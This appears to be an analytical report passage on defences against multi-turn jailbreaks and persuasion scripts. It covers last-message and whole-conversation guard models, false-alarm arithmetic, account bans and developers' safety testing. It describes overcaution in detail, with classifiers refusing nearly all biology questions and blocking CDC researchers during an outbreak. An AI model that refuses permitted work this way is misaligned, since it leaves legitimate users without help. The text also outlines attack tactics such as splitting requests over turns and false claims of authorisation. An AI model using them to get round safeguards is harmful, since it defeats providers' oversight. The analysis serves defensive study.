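Paraphrasing also defends against strings that work only when reproduced exactly, because rewording breaks them. But a claim that the manager has approved a refund keeps its meaning when reworded. The paraphrase may even have made some requests clearer, which would explain the higher success rate.

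Chance could also explain it, since runs of about 80 requests are too small to distinguish any of the three changes from zero. Neither 70.5% nor 76.8% is a whole number of successes out of 80, so those runs may not have covered the same requests as the baseline.

The guard model's result is the least conclusive. The 95% interval for its effect runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 12, so the guard might have been a fairly useful defence. BLUEPRINT can also try a different approach after a failure. Six blocked messages might have stopped six fixed scripts, because a fixed script can't adapt.

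Chen and colleagues argue that guards which check one message at a time miss the signs of harm, because these are spread over the user's claimed role, the reasons given and the order of the requests, and each message looks like ordinary work. They recommend tracking whether a user's requests become more concrete after a refusal, and whether harmless-looking pieces add up to something prohibited.

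### Judging the last message alone

Kumarappan and Mujoo proposed ignoring the conversation history and judging only the latest message. This would have worked well for GPT-4o mini on their own scripts about illegal activities, but they had written those scripts so that the final message contained the whole request.

Someone who knew about this defence could easily get round it by spreading the request over several turns. In the fifth message of the kettle script, the customer thanks the chatbot and tells it to go ahead, so a checker that reads only this message finds no mention of a late refund. Or a user might ask about two chemicals, get a full answer about the harmless one, and then write "do that for the second one", which doesn't name a chemical.

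Attacks of this kind are common enough to have their own test set, CoSafe, which Giarrusso and colleagues mention. It contains artificial conversations in which the harmful request refers back to something earlier. A checker that can't see the conversation history has to either let such messages through or block every message it can't interpret. Blocking all of those would make the chatbot almost unusable, because people constantly refer back to earlier turns.

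Earlier turns can also make a request harmless. Suppose another customer has shown that her kettle arrived broken, and the shop's policy allows late refunds for faulty goods. She then writes, "Can I have my money back, even though it's been 41 days?" By itself, this looks like a request to break the rules.

Context can also make a request more dangerous. In the tests by CCDH and CNN, a checker that read only the user's last question would have missed the violent intentions he had already stated.

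Judging the last message alone makes more sense as an additional check. A provider could block a reply if either the last message or the conversation as a whole looked harmful. This would catch scripts whose innocent opening makes the final request look milder. It would also flag more harmless conversations. If each check wrongly flags 0.5% of them and the errors are independent, the two together flag about 1%.

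### Reading the whole conversation

Giarrusso and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a detector that reads several turns together. The attacks came from 48 master's students in Rome, who had two hours each to jailbreak Minerva 7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers excluded the successes aimed at a secret word or the model's hidden instructions, and gave GPT-5 the user's messages from each of the remaining 91.

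GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) as jailbreak attempts. When its instructions included the researchers' list of jailbreak techniques, it recognised 71 (78.0%). With the list, it caught 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed two it had previously caught, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It missed 18 attacks both times.

The test included no harmless conversations, so it didn't measure how often GPT-5 would wrongly flag them. A detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The list may have helped GPT-5 recognise attacks, or it may only have made the model more likely to call any conversation an attack.

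The detector also had no access to the chatbot's replies, the same gap that contributed to GradSafe's poor results on Crescendo attacks.

In a second test, GPT-5 received both sides of the conversation except the final reply and had to name the techniques that were about to succeed. On average it found only 22% of the correct technique families, or 26% when it also had the list. Such an explanation would do little to help a human reviewer decide whether an alarm is justified.

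A guard model that rereads the full history at every turn also uses more computing. If all turns are the same length, it must read *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns instead of *n* over a conversation of *n* turns. That is a tolerable 15 instead of 5 for a five-message script, but 1,275 instead of 50 for a 50-turn conversation. Saving intermediate results can avoid much of this repetition.

Providers can combine fast and slow checks. Anthropic describes running classifiers in real time to block dangerous uses, and more powerful ones offline to look for jailbreaks afterwards. The offline check can be slower and more thorough, but it runs too late to keep an answer from the user.

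### Five thousand false alarms

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, and 100 of them are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It raises 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones (0.005 × 999,900). Only one alarm in 57 is real, even though the detector classifies 99.5% of all conversations correctly.

More generally, let *r* be the share of conversations that are abusive, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is *cr*/(*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*)), which is 1.8% here. Catching all 100 abusive conversations would raise it only to 2.0%. Reducing *f* tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to 15%. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

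A second, stronger check on the flagged conversations would help a lot. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, 81 true alarms and 50 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is optimistic, because if a small classifier flags a toxicologist's question as dangerous, a large one may well do the same.

How much 5,000 false alarms matter depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. Many users won't notice if it sends a single question to a slightly weaker model, but if the provider closes the account each time, it will remove 5,000 innocent customers to stop 90 guilty ones.

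### What strict safeguards cost honest users

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It reasoned that a broad block would let everyone else use Fable 5 weeks or months earlier, while it worked on a narrower block.

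Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks. All of these figures can be right, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity.

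Anthropic narrowed the block by rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asking internal and external experts to comment, and retraining the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. In the company's tests, the August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

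In the most troubling reported case, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). The article relays a Wall Street Journal report and doesn't say how many researchers were affected or whether the block delayed their work.

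It is hard to see how a guard model could have avoided this from the conversation alone, because a persuasion script would probably include the same claim to work for the CDC. Ignoring that claim would defeat the pretext, but it would also mean disregarding the explanation when it is true.

Checking users outside the conversation avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has the strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, and a script pasted into a chat can't influence that decision. But they have to apply in advance, so this doesn't help a researcher who first needs the model on the second day of an outbreak.

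Safeguards can also interfere with work unrelated to the danger. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's benchmark table, in which Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. The two models have identical weights, and paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity.

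According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of the new models ran on the fallback model, the weaker model that takes over after a block. Switching models may therefore give a persistent user a chatbot that is easier to persuade. In the study of Anthropic's models described earlier, attacks succeeded about twice as often on Opus 4.8, the original fallback, as on Fable 5. The switch can still reduce the harm, because a less capable model can give less help with dangerous tasks.

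### Banning the people who ask

Providers usually act against accounts after the chatbot has already answered, as in the GAO tests. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. OpenAI banned the accounts involved, but the users had already received information that experts who read some of the conversations judged dangerously accurate.

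Bans are also easy to evade for people who prepare. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. The company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards after finding researchers using Claude for work that might help develop biological weapons. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, adds that in every case Anthropic suspected the users of having ties to a government or military in a banned country, deliberately hiding their location and identity, or both. The rules on who may use Claude had evidently not kept them out.

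In one case, the researchers reached Claude through another company's platform. A provider in this position may see only the platform's account. Closing that account would also cut off the platform's other customers.

Accounts do give a provider a record over time, which a single conversation can't. Suppose the provider acts only when at least two of an account's ten latest conversations have raised an alarm. If each harmless conversation has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, only about one innocent account in 900 will reach two alarms.

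False alarms aren't spread evenly over users. If a virologist's work gives each of her conversations a 20% chance of a false alarm, she has a 62% chance of at least two in ten conversations. A rule that rarely flags the average customer by mistake would flag most people in her position. A provider could reduce this problem by having a person review each case before closing an account, or by excluding verified professionals from the count.

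### What the developers' own tests cover

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The two kinds of result can evidently diverge, so a good single-message score is little evidence of how a model will behave in longer conversations.

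Safety instructions also improved the results when Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its consumer website, which adds them before each conversation. A shop that builds its own chatbot on the same model has to write its own instructions, so its chatbot may be less careful than the one on claude.ai.

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 across safety tests and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated the multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect how attackers now behave, and found the model comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6. When a company updates a test, it can compare the new scores with an older model's only if it reruns that model on the updated test. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports better refusals in longer interactions.

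Customers can't learn from a company's comparison with its own previous model how often attacks succeed against either one, or whether a competitor's model would do better. An overall multi-turn score also can't separate the effects of persuasion cues, conversation history and an adaptive attacker. Cisco's five-turn attacks are a useful outside check because Cisco used them to compare models from five companies.

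Results for guard models tend to be even narrower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The US government had imposed export controls on the models because of this technique. Anthropic built the classifier with that technique in mind, so the figure doesn't show how well it would block others.

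Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but many smaller failures could still exist, because a script that extracts one moderately harmful answer would rate low on two of the company's four severity criteria.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, notes that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify in Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour. This may be the most relevant weakness for persuasion scripts. The customer with the kettle makes such a claim when he says that the manager has approved his refund. Classifiers for biology and hacking won't help the shop here. Its best protection is probably a payment system, separate from the chatbot, that rejects refunds after 30 days unless a manager has recorded an approval.
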